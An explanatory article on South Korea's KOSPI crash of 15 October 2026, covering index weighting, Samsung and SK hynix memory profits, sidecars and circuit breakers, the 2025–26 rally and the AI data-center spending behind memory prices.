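# South Korea's KOSPI crash in the AI chip selloff of October 2026

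## The KOSPI, its two chipmakers and its trading halts

On Thursday, 15 October 2026, South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, closed 7.57% lower at 5,554.22. The market lost nearly 400 trillion won (about $298 billion) in value that day, according to *Black Thursday* (Lee, 2026). During the session, the KOSPI and the smaller Kosdaq index both fell more than 8%, which triggered a halt of all trading, according to Xinhua's *South Korea's KOSPI, KOSDAQ trigger circuit breaker after plunging over 8 pct* (2026). The KOSPI fell 14.46% over the week, reportedly its worst week since October 2008. The fall drew attention well outside Korea because Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which make memory chips for AI data centers, accounted for roughly half of the index, and investors had begun to doubt that spending on those data centers would last.

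### How the index moves

KOSPI stands for Korea Composite Stock Price Index. It covers every common share on the main board of the Korea Exchange, the company that runs the country's stock and derivatives markets. Korea Exchange's *KOSPI* describes the calculation. The exchange takes the total market value of those shares (price times number of shares, added up over all companies), divides it by the total on 4 January 1980 and multiplies by 100. It adjusts the totals when companies issue new shares or merge, so that the index does not jump merely because there are more shares to count. With that adjustment, a level of 5,554 means that the market is worth about 55 times what it was worth at the start of 1980.

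Big companies move such an index more than small ones, and it is easy to work out by how much. Over any one day,

index return = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where r is a share's own return for the day and w is its weight, meaning its fraction of total market value at the previous close. Each product w × r is that share's contribution. Take an invented market of three companies, worth 1,000 trillion won together:

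| Company | Value at previous close (trillion won) | Weight | Return | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 500 | 50% | −10% | −5 |
| Beta | 300 | 30% | −10% | −3 |
| Gamma | 200 | 20% | +5% | +1 |
| Whole market | 1,000 | 100% | −7% | −7 |

The market ends the day worth 930 trillion won, and the index falls 7%. A plain average of the three returns would give a fall of 5%. The index falls more because the two losers are also the two largest companies. Gamma would have had to rise 40% to keep the index flat.

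Weights also change as prices move. If Alpha's price doubled while the other two stayed the same, Alpha would go from half of the market to two-thirds of it, without anyone choosing to make the index depend more on it. Nothing in the KOSPI's method limits this. The index uses simple market-value weighting and includes even illiquid shares, a limitation the exchange acknowledged when it launched a broader index, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Exchange Announces 'Integrated Market Conditions and Indices by Market Size'*.

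Futures, options and many index funds follow a narrower index, the KOSPI 200, according to Korea Exchange's *KRX INDICES*. To pick its 200 companies, the exchange sorts eligible shares into ten industry groups and takes the largest in each until they make up 85% of the group's value, skipping those that trade too thinly. It then weights them by free float, the shares available to trade, which excludes blocks that a founding family or parent company never sells. Korea Exchange's *KOSPI 200 Index Methodology Guide* (2020) records that the exchange capped any one company's weight at 30% in June 2019 to limit concentration, then dropped the cap in April 2020.

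The Kosdaq is a separate market with its own index, and it lists mainly smaller and younger companies, many of them in technology. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix trade on the main board, so their shares count directly in the KOSPI and the KOSPI 200 but not in the Kosdaq index. Many of their suppliers trade on the Kosdaq, which is one way a fall in memory chip stocks spreads to that market.

### What Samsung Electronics and SK hynix sell

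Samsung Electronics makes phones, televisions and home appliances, and it manufactures chips designed by other companies. It also has one of the two largest memory businesses in the world. SK hynix sells little besides memory. Their main rival is the American company Micron. The lead changes hands between the two Korean firms. *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, reports that Samsung regained first place in DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2025.

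Both companies make DRAM and NAND flash memory. DRAM is a computer's fast working memory. It stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away and needs constant refreshing, so it loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash traps its charge, so it keeps data without power. It is slower than DRAM but cheaper per bit, and is used for storage in phones and solid-state drives.

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of thin DRAM chips connected vertically through the silicon and placed right beside the processor. The short distance and the large number of connections let data flow much faster. Naji, in *Total Recall*, an analysis for the investment bank William Blair, put one stack of the HBM3E generation at 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes per second, against 50 to 100 gigabytes per second for a module of DDR5, the ordinary server DRAM. HBM also sold for three to four times the price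 of ordinary DRAM. Naji estimated its gross margins at 55% to 65%, compared with the 25% to 45% that DRAM had historically earned. SK hynix had about 60% of the market for the HBM3 generation and used more than half of its DRAM wafers for HBM.

An AI server needs a lot of fast memory because a language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, and the processor has to read a large part of them from memory again for each new piece of text it produces. In a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, the parameters alone fill a terabyte. A fast DDR5 module would take ten seconds to deliver that terabyte once. One HBM3E stack would take less than a second, and an AI processor uses several stacks in parallel.

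Besides its parameters, a model keeps intermediate data for every conversation in progress, and this data grows with the length of the text and the number of users. Much of it can overflow into ordinary server memory. TechInsights' *System Memory is No Longer an Afterthought in AI Server Design* (2026) described DDR memory as a primary constraint in the design of servers that run finished models, now that these servers handle thousands of sessions at once.

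An ordinary server usually has between a few hundred gigabytes and a couple of terabytes of DRAM, and no HBM. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI processors, puts 72 of them in a rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72. The rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM and another 54 terabytes of low-power DRAM, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. That is almost 290 gigabytes of HBM per processor, and the rack has 50% more HBM than its predecessor. For a 100-megawatt data center with 40,000 of these processors, NVIDIA lists 12 petabytes (12 million gigabytes) of HBM and up to 30 petabytes of DRAM for the accompanying general-purpose processors.

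Chipmakers use the same factories for HBM and ordinary DRAM. TrendForce (2025) reported that a gigabyte of HBM takes up four times as much production capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. A factory that switches to HBM therefore ships far fewer gigabytes in total, so demand from AI can leave makers of laptops and phones short of memory. Prices can then rise faster for ordinary DRAM than for HBM. In forecasts that S&P Global (2026) gathered in January, analysts expected Samsung's revenue per bit of ordinary DRAM to more than double over the year and its HBM prices to rise by about 8%.

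### When trading stops

Korea has two market-wide trading halts. The sidecar, introduced in 1996, suspends one class of orders for five minutes, and the circuit breaker stops all trading.

The sidecar addresses selling that spreads from futures to shares. A KOSPI 200 future is a contract on the value of the index at a later date. When heavy selling pushes the futures price below the value of the shares, an arbitrage trader can buy the future, sell the shares and keep the difference. Software sends the share orders in one bundle, so a fall in futures can pull shares down within seconds. In its Kosdaq rules, Korea Exchange counts all such index arbitrage as program trading, along with any trade by one person in ten or more of the index's stocks at once.

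During a sidecar, the exchange delays bundled sell orders after a fall or bundled buy orders after a rise. Regular orders from individual investors and futures trading continue as usual. On the main board, the exchange can use the sidecar only once a day, and never in the first five minutes or the last 40 minutes of the session (DigitalToday, 2026). According to the same report, futures had dropped 5.21%, from 771.50 to 731.30, at the year's first sell-side sidecar. The Kosdaq sidecar requires Kosdaq 150 futures to move at least 6% and the index itself to move at least 3% in the same direction.

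Only a fall in the share index itself triggers a circuit breaker. The main-board thresholds below come from Korea Exchange's *Circuit Breakers in stock market*. The index levels assume a previous close of 6,000, near the KOSPI's level just before 15 October.

| Measure | Trigger, lasting one minute | Index level | What stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidecar | KOSPI 200 futures at least 5% up or down | – | Program orders in the direction of the move | 5 minutes |
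| Circuit breaker, Level 1 | KOSPI at least 8% down | 5,520 | All share trading and the linked futures and options | 20 minutes |
| Circuit breaker, Level 2 | KOSPI at least 15% down, and 1% below the point where Level 1 began | 5,100 | The same | 20 minutes |
| Circuit breaker, Level 3 | KOSPI at least 20% down, and 1% below the point where Level 2 began | 4,800 | All trading | Rest of the day |

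When prices collapse all at once, the extra 1% keeps the market from reopening and then halting again on a trivial move. If the index had already fallen to 5,110 when Level 1 began, it would have to fall further, to about 5,059, to trigger Level 2. During a Level 1 or Level 2 halt, investors can cancel waiting orders but cannot place new ones, and at Level 3 they can do neither.

Each level can take effect once a day. Levels 1 and 2 do not apply in the last 40 minutes of trading, which leaves the exchange time to set closing prices. After 2:50 p.m., only a 20% fall can halt the market, and only if Level 2 has already taken effect. The Kosdaq has the same three thresholds. After a 20-minute halt there, Korea Exchange collects orders for another ten minutes and matches them all at a single price, so investors wait half an hour for normal trading. When a single share moves too abruptly, Korea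 Exchange collects orders in it for two minutes and matches them in the same way.

The sidecar's continued usefulness is disputed. The exchange used it three times on the main board in all of 2025. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, reports that the count for 2026 had reached 49 by 23 September, compared with 26 in the crisis year of 2008. The rules behind those triggers date from 2001. Critics cited by Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, say that orders pile up during the five-minute pause and flood in afterwards, and that traders who see the threshold coming rush to sell before it, which speeds up the fall. The United States gave up its own sidecar in 1999, after its securities regulator found that such halts could interfere with price discovery. On the other side, the economist Shin Se-don told Lee that some correction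 was inevitable after so much overheating, and a five-minute pause in one class of orders could hardly have prevented that.

### Measuring fear, and counting who sells

The VKOSPI, an index of expected volatility that the Korea Exchange has published since April 2009, shows part of the reason for so many sidecars. Options on the KOSPI 200 pay off when the index moves far enough, so their prices rise when traders expect large moves. The exchange uses those prices to calculate the implied volatility over the next 30 days. Like the VIX, its American counterpart, the VKOSPI is an annualized percentage. Dividing it by about 16, the square root of the number of trading days in a year, gives the rough size of a typical daily move.

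The VKOSPI, which measures the KOSPI's expected volatility, closed at 91.23 on 9 June 2026, above the previous record of 89.30 from October 2008, Herald Business reported. That corresponds to a typical daily move of nearly 6%. Because a 5% move is enough to trigger a sidecar, sidecars become routine at that level of volatility.

The VKOSPI measures the expected size of moves, not their direction, and its June record came on a day when shares soared. It may also overstate the size of those moves. Jeon Gyun, a researcher at Samsung Securities, told Herald Business that option prices overreact in extreme conditions because foreign investors dominate the Korean options market and few local institutions sell options. The index climbed further, to about 97 on the morning of 29 June, according to 김 (2026), in *코스피 변동성지수 급등…'금융위기 이후' 최고치 또 경신*. It stayed far below that level in October, and was just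 under 50 on the Monday after the worst week since 2008, according to 송 (2026), in *'변동성지수' 다시 50선 턱밑…코스피, 어디까지 밀리나*.

The exchange also reports how much foreign, institutional and retail investors buy and sell each trading day. Institutional investors are Korean brokerages, asset managers, insurers, banks and pension funds, and retail investors are private individuals. The exchange reports pension funds separately as well, and Lee (2026) used those figures in *KOSPI's biggest October rout problem* to ask who was left to buy.

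A group's net selling is the value of what it sold minus the value of what it bought. Every sale has a buyer, so the net figures for all groups add up to zero. The figures for the three main groups alone may not add up to zero. On 15 October, foreigners sold a net 3.62 trillion won of main-board shares, while institutions and individuals together bought a net 2.98 trillion. The rest went to buyers the exchange counts separately, including companies buying back their own shares.

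The net sellers in these tables are sometimes responsible for a fall, but a price can also drop because buyers offer less, whoever is selling. The Kosdaq lost 7.65% on the same day, although 윤 (2026) reported in *코스피·코스닥 7% 폭락 마감⋯증시 동반 '패닉'* that foreigners were net buyers of 216 billion won in that market.

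## How memory chips came to dominate the Korean market, 2025 to June 2026

The KOSPI rose about 280%, from 2,399.49 at the end of 2024 to 9,114.55 at the close on 22 June 2026. Most of the rise came after June 2025. The Korea Times (2026) gives the dates when the index passed most of its round-number milestones.

| Date | Level | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | 2,399.49 | Last close of the year |
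| 20 June 2025 | 3,000 | Mark crossed |
| 27 October 2025 | 4,000 | Mark crossed |
| 30 December 2025 | 4,214.17 | Last close of the year |
| 22 January 2026 | 5,000 | Mark crossed |
| 25 February 2026 | 6,000 | Mark crossed |
| 4 March 2026 | 5,093.54 | Close after a two-day crash |
| 15 May 2026 | 8,000 | Mark crossed |
| 18 June 2026 | 9,063.84 | First close above 9,000 |
| 19 June 2026 | 9,385.59 | Highest level during a session |
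| 22 June 2026 | 9,114.55 | Highest close |

The KOSPI had first reached 3,000 in 2021, but it had never reached 4,000 before this rally. This time it rose from 3,000 to 4,000 in 129 days, then reached 5,000 in another 87 days and 6,000 in 34 more.

Newspapers disagree about when the KOSPI first passed 8,000. The Korea Times gives 26 May, while Edaily's *"꿈이 아냐" 9000피 현실이 됐다…사상 최고치 경신(상보)* (2026) gives 15 May. Both dates could be right if the index passed 8,000 during the session on 15 May and first closed above it on 26 May.

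The KOSPI's often-quoted peak of about 9,385 is an intraday high. The index first closed above 9,000 on 18 June, according to The Star's *South Korea's KOSPI index tops 9,000 as chipmakers hit records* (2026). The next day it rose as high as 9,385.59 but closed slightly down at 9,052.42, as doubts about US-Iran talks weighed on the market, according to Lee (2026) in *KOSPI slips from record high amid US-Iran uncertainty*. The record close of 9,114 came in the following session, on Monday 22 June. SBS Star's *Kospi Hits Another Record High to Close at 9,114 Amid Iran Negotiations* (2026) attributes that day's rise to individual investors, who bought a net 2.12 trillion won of shares after the index opened about 1% lower.

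By the close on 15 October, the KOSPI was 39.1% below its record close and 40.8% below its intraday high. Lee put the fall from the intraday high at 40.4%, which does not match the index levels in the same article.

### Memory prices and profits

Samsung's results in early 2025 showed little sign of a boom. Its chip division earned just 1.1 trillion won in the first quarter, which Samsung (2025) attributed to falling memory prices and lower HBM sales. Export controls on AI chips had reduced demand, and some customers were delaying orders until Samsung's improved HBM3E arrived. In the second quarter, the whole company's operating profit dropped to 4.7 trillion won as it wrote down its memory inventory and took one-off costs from China-related export restrictions on its non-memory chips (Samsung, 2025).

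SK hynix already had the stronger position in HBM, and it made 7.44 trillion won on sales of 17.64 trillion in the first quarter of 2025, according to RTTNews' *SK hynix Q1 net income rises*.

Memory prices began to rise in the second half of 2025. For the third quarter, Samsung (2025) reported record memory sales, better prices and much smaller write-downs. Eastern Mirror quoted a Korea Investment & Securities estimate that world prices of DRAM and NAND flash rose by about 40% in the fourth quarter from the previous three months. By then the shortage had spread beyond AI memory. Samsung (2026) attributed its record quarter to strong demand for conventional DRAM and higher HBM sales, and SK hynix (2026) also described a sharp increase in demand for ordinary server memory. HBM takes up so much factory capacity that makers could not increase production of every type of memory at once.

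Then the increases got larger. In the first quarter of 2026, sales at Samsung's chip division rose 86% from the previous quarter, despite what Samsung (2026) called limited supply availability. In the second quarter they rose another 56%, and SK hynix (2026) again reported significant price increases for both DRAM and NAND. The table gives the results in trillions of won.

| Quarter | Samsung revenue | Samsung operating profit | Of which chip division | SK hynix revenue | SK hynix operating profit | SK hynix operating margin |
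|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 79.1 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 42% |
| Q2 2025 | 74.6 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 22.2 | 9.2 | 41% |
| Q3 2025 | 86.1 | 12.2 | 7.0 | 24.4 | 11.4 | 47% |
| Q4 2025 | 93.8 | 20.1 | 16.4 | 32.8 | 19.2 | 58% |
| Q1 2026 | 133.9 | 57.2 | 53.7 | 52.6 | 37.6 | 72% |
| Q2 2026 | 171.5 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 60.5 | 76% |

Samsung's chip division and SK hynix together earned 8.5 trillion won in the first quarter of 2025 and almost 150 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. Higher prices account for most of the increase. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, SK hynix's revenue rose by 19.7 trillion won and its operating profit by 18.4 trillion, so about 93% of the extra revenue became profit. Charging more for the same chips adds few costs, while making more chips requires more materials, power and labor. For the same reason, memory profits can shrink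 quickly when prices fall.

By the second quarter of 2026, Samsung earned virtually all of its operating profit from chips, which also mattered in October. In the first quarter of 2025 it still fit its usual description as a diversified company, with chips bringing in about a sixth of its operating profit and the phone and network businesses making 4.3 trillion won. In the second quarter of 2026 the phone and network businesses lost 0.7 trillion won, partly because of the rising cost of components, and televisions and appliances made a slight loss, as Samsung (2026) reported. The electronics business was large but barely profitable, so investors who bought Samsung shares in mid-2026 were mainly buying a memory company. Cheaper memory would help the phone business recover, but the gain would be small beside the chip division's profit.

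Samsung's profits came largely from the general memory shortage that AI had caused, and HBM was not the main reason for its gains. After first-quarter results beat analysts' forecasts by a wide margin, *Samsung postQ snapshot* (Rupani, 2026) still listed HBM among the company's weak spots. Relying on the shortage made Samsung dependent on AI spending even where it was not selling memory for AI processors.

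SK hynix's 76% operating margin in the second quarter was higher than the 65.6% of NVIDIA, whose processors use its memory, and the 60.3% of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. Among the companies Edaily compared, only Micron had a higher margin, at 81.2%. Even so, SK hynix's revenue and operating profit were each about 5% below analysts' consensus. Its net profit was 93.9 trillion won, more than its revenue. *SK Hynix postQ* (Ansari and Kyal, 2026) attributed the strong net profit partly to favorable non-operating items, so operating profit is a better measure of what the memory business earned.

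The second-quarter results came out at the end of July, more than a month after the index peaked. In June investors had only the first-quarter figures, so share prices at the record close were partly based on guesses that the second quarter would be much better and about how later quarters would go. SK hynix had signed long-term supply agreements with around ten customers by July to make those later quarters more predictable, and was negotiating more.

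### The crash of 3 and 4 March

The rally's sharpest setback before the summer came when the Iran conflict disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which about 20 million barrels of oil pass through each day. Investors sold Korean shares much more heavily than those of other Asian countries. South Korea was exposed because it is the world's fourth-largest buyer of oil and gets around 70% of it from the Middle East, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Traders also attributed the selling to the size of the earlier gains, since Korean shares had doubled in a year and many investors had large profits to protect.

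The KOSPI fell 7.24% on Tuesday 3 March and 12.06% on Wednesday 4 March (Bizz Buzz, *South Korean markets in freefall, log steepest drop since 2001*, 2026). Over the two sessions it went from 6,244.13 to 5,093.54, a loss of 18.4%. Tuesday's drop of 452.22 points was the largest in the index's history until Wednesday's drop of 698.37. In percentage terms, Wednesday's fall slightly exceeded the previous record of 12.02%, set on 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks in the United States. Some headlines therefore called it the worst day since 2001 and others the worst on record.

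A sell-side sidecar took effect shortly after the market opened on Wednesday. At around 11:17 a.m., circuit breakers halted both the KOSPI and Kosdaq markets for the first time since August 2024. Financial News (2026) reported that institutions sold a net 588.7 billion won of main-board shares that day. That is tiny compared with the several hundred trillion won of market value lost, which is consistent with buyers having withdrawn their bids.

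Samsung lost 11.7% on 4 March and SK hynix 9.6%, according to Euronews' *South Korean stocks suffer worst day on record amid Iran war shocks* (2026). Both fell by less than the index, which lost 12.06%, so the rest of the market as a whole must have fallen by more. The crash stemmed from the country's energy supply, which affects airlines, refiners and factories more directly than it affects the price of DRAM.

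The KOSPI rose 57% in less than eleven weeks, from 5,093.54 to the 8,000 mark. In late April, SK hynix and Samsung published first-quarter profits far above any in their history. SK hynix (2026) attributed its record to strong AI demand for its more valuable products. A peace agreement between the United States and Iran then helped the index reach a series of record highs in the week before it passed 9,000. Investors who had bought during the March panic learned to see a sharp fall in Korean shares as an opportunity, which was reasonable as long as the companies' profits kept growing.

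### Half of an index

When the KOSPI first closed above 9,000, strong gains in a few large semiconductor and IT stocks hid weakness elsewhere in the market, as the title of Lee (2026), *Chip giants push KOSPI past 9,000, masking broader market weakness*, suggests.

The companies' weights in the index can be estimated from their market values. On 15 October 2026 the KOSPI fell about 455 points, erasing nearly 400 trillion won of market value, or roughly 0.88 trillion won per point. The results are only approximate because this ratio changes when companies list or issue shares, and press totals for market value may include preferred shares that the index leaves out.

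SK hynix made up about 13% of the KOSPI's market value in late January, which can be calculated from its plan to cancel some of its own shares. The company valued those 15.3 million shares, 2.1% of its total, at 12.2 trillion won at the closing price on 27 January, so the whole company was worth about 580 trillion won. The KOSPI was near 5,000 at the time, and the market was worth around 4,400 trillion won.

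Samsung became the first Korean company worth more than 1,000 trillion won, according to the review of 2025 in its *Letter to Shareholders*. DigitalToday reported that Samsung's value had passed 2,000 trillion won by early June 2026. The KOSPI was then between 8,000 and 9,000, which puts Samsung's weight in the index between 25% and 29%. In October, Samsung and SK hynix made up roughly half of the KOSPI. If Samsung's weight was still near its June level, SK hynix's must have risen from 13% in January to more than 20%.

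How much of the index's rise did they cause? If a group of companies has weight w₀ when the index stands at I₀, and w₁ when it stands at I₁, its share of the gain is

(w₁I₁ − w₀I₀) / (I₁ − I₀)

provided that new share issues are small enough to ignore. The two chipmakers had about a third of the KOSPI at the end of 2025, when it stood at 4,214. If they had half of it at the record close of 9,115, they contributed about 64% of the rise in between. Some press accounts put the figure as high as 70%, which would require a combined weight of about 53% at the peak. On the assumption of one half, the value of the two companies more than tripled in under six months, while everything else on the main board gained a little over 60%. The rest of the market did well, then, but it was a different sort of rally.

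Some of the rest of the index also depended on memory chips. SK Square, a listed holding company, owns about a fifth of SK hynix, and its shares move largely with the value of that stake. Because the KOSPI weights companies by their full market value, it counts the stake twice, directly in SK hynix's weight and indirectly in SK Square's.

If SK hynix makes up 20% of the index, SK Square's stake in it is worth as much as 4% of the whole market. Holding companies usually trade for less than the value of what they own, and at a 50% discount the stake adds 2% to the index through SK Square's shares. If SK hynix falls 10% and the discount stays the same, the value of that 2% also falls 10%. SK Inc. owns nearly a third of SK Square, so part of the same stake is counted in the index a third time. Samsung Life Insurance and Samsung C&T own shares in Samsung Electronics, which has a similar effect.

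Suppliers add to the exposure, though less predictably, because they have other customers. A more complete measure is

exposure = w(Samsung) + w(SK hynix) + Σ bⱼwⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of another company j, and bⱼ is the percentage its shares typically move when the two chipmakers move 1%. To take invented numbers, let the chipmakers have 50%, SK Square 2% with a b of 1, and a set of suppliers and affiliates 6% with an average b of 0.5. The exposure is then 55%, and a 10% fall in memory shares takes 5.5% off the index. The KOSPI 200 avoids part of the double counting, since its free-float weights leave SK Square's block out of SK hynix's weight. It still includes SK Square itself. Leveraged funds on the two shares later magnified these moves.

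South Korea's economy was much less concentrated in chips than its stock market, though it was becoming more so. Chips made up about $173 billion of the country's roughly $710 billion of exports in 2025, or just over 24%, even before the largest price increases of 2026. Chipmakers' weight of one half in the share index was about twice that, and it reflected expected future profits, which change far faster than shipments.

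### The reforms and the Korea discount

Supporters of President Lee Jae Myung, who took office on 4 June 2025 after promising voters a KOSPI of 5,000, had another explanation for the rally. Korean shares had long traded at lower multiples of profits and assets than comparable shares abroad, a gap known as the Korea discount. Many people blame the founding families who control large business groups through small stakes, pay low dividends and arrange mergers that favor themselves over outside shareholders. If the law stopped these practices, investors should be willing to pay more for each won of profit.

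The National Assembly changed the Commercial Act in three steps. In July 2025 it extended directors' duty of loyalty, which had covered only the company, to shareholders as well. Before that, a board could approve a merger on terms that hurt minority shareholders and argue that the company itself had lost nothing. The same amendment tightened a rule that limits a controlling shareholder and its allies to 3% of the votes in audit committee elections.

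In August 2025 a second amendment required listed companies with assets of at least 2 trillion won to allow cumulative voting, which gives each share as many votes as there are board seats to fill and lets an investor put them all on one candidate. If five seats are open, a majority shareholder wins all of them under ordinary voting, but under cumulative voting anyone who holds just over a sixth of the shares can be sure of electing one director.

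A third amendment, in February 2026, requires companies to cancel the shares they buy back, generally within a year and with some exceptions. Bought-back shares carry no vote while the company holds them, but in a fight over control the company could sell them to a friendly investor, who could then vote. Cancellation prevents this and makes the financial benefit of a buyback permanent, because the other shares' claim on profits grows when the company buys shares back and would shrink again if it resold them.

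SK hynix announced its own share cancellation in January, before that law passed, along with an extra dividend of 1 trillion won. The direct effect on shareholders was modest. The company already held the shares, so cancelling them did not change profit per share. Dividends for 2025, including the extra payment, totalled 2.1 trillion won, about 5% of the year's net profit. Per share, they came to less than 0.4% of the January share price.

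The timing suggests that the reforms contributed to the first stage of the rally. The KOSPI returned to 3,000 about two weeks after the president took office, in a quarter when Samsung's chip division made almost no profit. Profits at the time cannot explain that rise, although investors may have foreseen the recovery in memory. But the climb from 2,399 to 3,000 was only about a sixth of the total rise to June 2026, measured in compound growth. Investors also had other good news in those months, as the political crisis that followed the declaration of martial law in December 2024 had ended.

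From late 2025, the evidence doesn't fit a shrinking discount, which would make share prices rise faster than profits. At Samsung and SK hynix, profits rose much faster than share prices. Samsung's market value roughly doubled from 1,000 trillion won to 2,000 trillion, while its quarterly operating profit rose from 20.1 trillion won at the end of 2025 to 89.5 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. Its market value therefore fell from about 12 times annualized operating profit to less than 6 times. Over a shorter period, SK hynix's shares rose 49%, from about 797,000 won in late January to 1,188,000 won when it reported earnings in April, while its quarterly operating profit almost doubled.

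The reforms may have had an effect that these multiples don't show. Investors tend to pay low multiples for memory companies when profits are unusually high, because they expect those profits to fall again, and this could hide a general improvement in how they value Korean companies. The reforms may also have done more for companies outside the chip industry. DigitalToday reported that some financial and holding-company stocks were among the few other large ones to rise on the Monday in early June when Samsung kept its market value of 2,000 trillion won. Governance reform should help those stocks, but they were not large enough to lift the index to 9,000. Memory profits explain far more of the 2026 rise than company law does, and no change to the Commercial Act could protect the index if investors lost confidence in those profits.

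## How AI spending turns into memory profits, and how that can reverse

Samsung's and SK hynix's profits depend on how much a small group of mostly American companies spend on data centers. Those companies pay partly from their own cash flow and partly with borrowed money. The servers they order need memory, and when memory is scarce, buyers bid up its price. Most of the increase becomes profit for the two chipmakers. If the spending falls, demand for memory falls too, which lowers prices and profits.

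### From borrowed money to data centers

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and the chips in them) in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). For the whole year they planned $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In January they had expected to spend at least $640 billion. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering data-center capacity.

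Even companies this profitable struggle to pay such sums from their earnings. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. In the third quarter, Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion and its capital expenditure was $34.9 billion, which left it about $2.1 billion short. 央广网's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) puts the shortfall at $9.1 billion for Alphabet and $33.5 billion for Amazon, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Not all of this went into data centers, since Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of the AI processors it sells to other companies. Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within a year, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

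Companies pay most of a data center's cost before it opens and earn it back over years, so negative free cash flow doesn't show that the investment is failing. Third-quarter cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. But the companies need to borrow, possibly for some time. The rating agency S&P Global expects six big spenders (these four plus Oracle and SpaceX) to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

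Cloud companies and data-center developers had sold almost $368 billion of bonds in 2026 by late October, more than six times as much as in the same period of 2025, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports two broader estimates of AI-related debt: $599 billion by late November, and more than $680 billion from the Federal Reserve. The Fed's figure includes bonds that only large institutions may buy.

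If bond investors became less willing to lend, a company like Microsoft could keep building for a while. AI infrastructure companies such as CoreWeave, which rent out computing power and buy much of their equipment on credit, would have to cut orders much sooner. Investors became much more worried about this kind of financing in October.

### From servers to memory prices

According to TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027* (2026), worldwide server shipments would grow 17% in 2026. Spending on memory rose far faster, mostly because of higher contract prices, which large customers usually renegotiate each quarter. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) reports that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and would rise about another 270% in 2026. A gigabyte of server DRAM would therefore cost about six times as much at the end of 2026 as in mid-2025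 (1.64 × 3.70 ≈ 6.1).

Analysts disagree about how much of cloud companies' capital expenditure goes to memory. TrendForce estimated 47% for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026) reports a figure of roughly 30% from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024. The consultancy Deloitte's *why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* also estimates about 30%. NVIDIA's discounts may explain part of the gap. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA buys memory well below market rates, so an estimate that values all memory at the market price would be too high.

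Even the lower figure makes a few customers very important. If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend $730 billion and 30% to 47% of it pays for memory, their memory spending comes to roughly $220–340 billion, including the memory in the servers and processors they buy. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide memory revenue of $837 billion for the year, so on these rough numbers the four companies account for between a quarter and two-fifths of it.

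TrendForce estimated that HBM and server memory modules would make up 51% of all DRAM bits supplied in 2026, which is probably the best measure of how much DRAM depends on data centers. Their share of factory capacity must be higher, because HBM needs more capacity per bit. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the think tank CSIS, gives a larger figure of 70%, but that is for all memory output, including flash. TrendForce also relayed an earlier estimate of nearly 20% of DRAM capacity, but that covers only AI use and leaves out the many ordinary servers in data centers.

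TrendForce estimated that the shortage behind the price increases was small, with DRAM supply only 1% to 2% below demand in 2026. Prices could still multiply because data-center owners barely reduce their orders when memory gets more expensive. A rack of AI processors costs millions of dollars and is useless without memory, so its owner would rather overpay for memory than leave the rack idle. Makers of cheaper devices are less able to absorb higher prices. Rising memory costs helped reduce smartphone production, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026).

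Before this boom, the largest quarterly increases in DRAM prices were around 35%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, prices rose 53% to 58%, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*. They rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), which gives a forecast of about 20% for the fourth. TrendForce forecast a smaller fourth-quarter rise of 10% to 15% for conventional DRAM, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). On either forecast, prices were still rising when the KOSPI crashed in October, but much more slowly than in spring.

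These increases do not automatically raise a company's average price by the same amount. SK hynix's average DRAM price rose only about 30% in the second quarter, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion*. HBM probably explains much of the difference, because SK hynix negotiates HBM prices with its largest customers well in advance. Still, as at the start of the year, nearly all the extra revenue became profit. From the second quarter to the third, SK hynix's revenue rose by 25.3 trillion won to 104.6 trillion, and its operating profit rose by 22.8 trillion to 83.3 trillion, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

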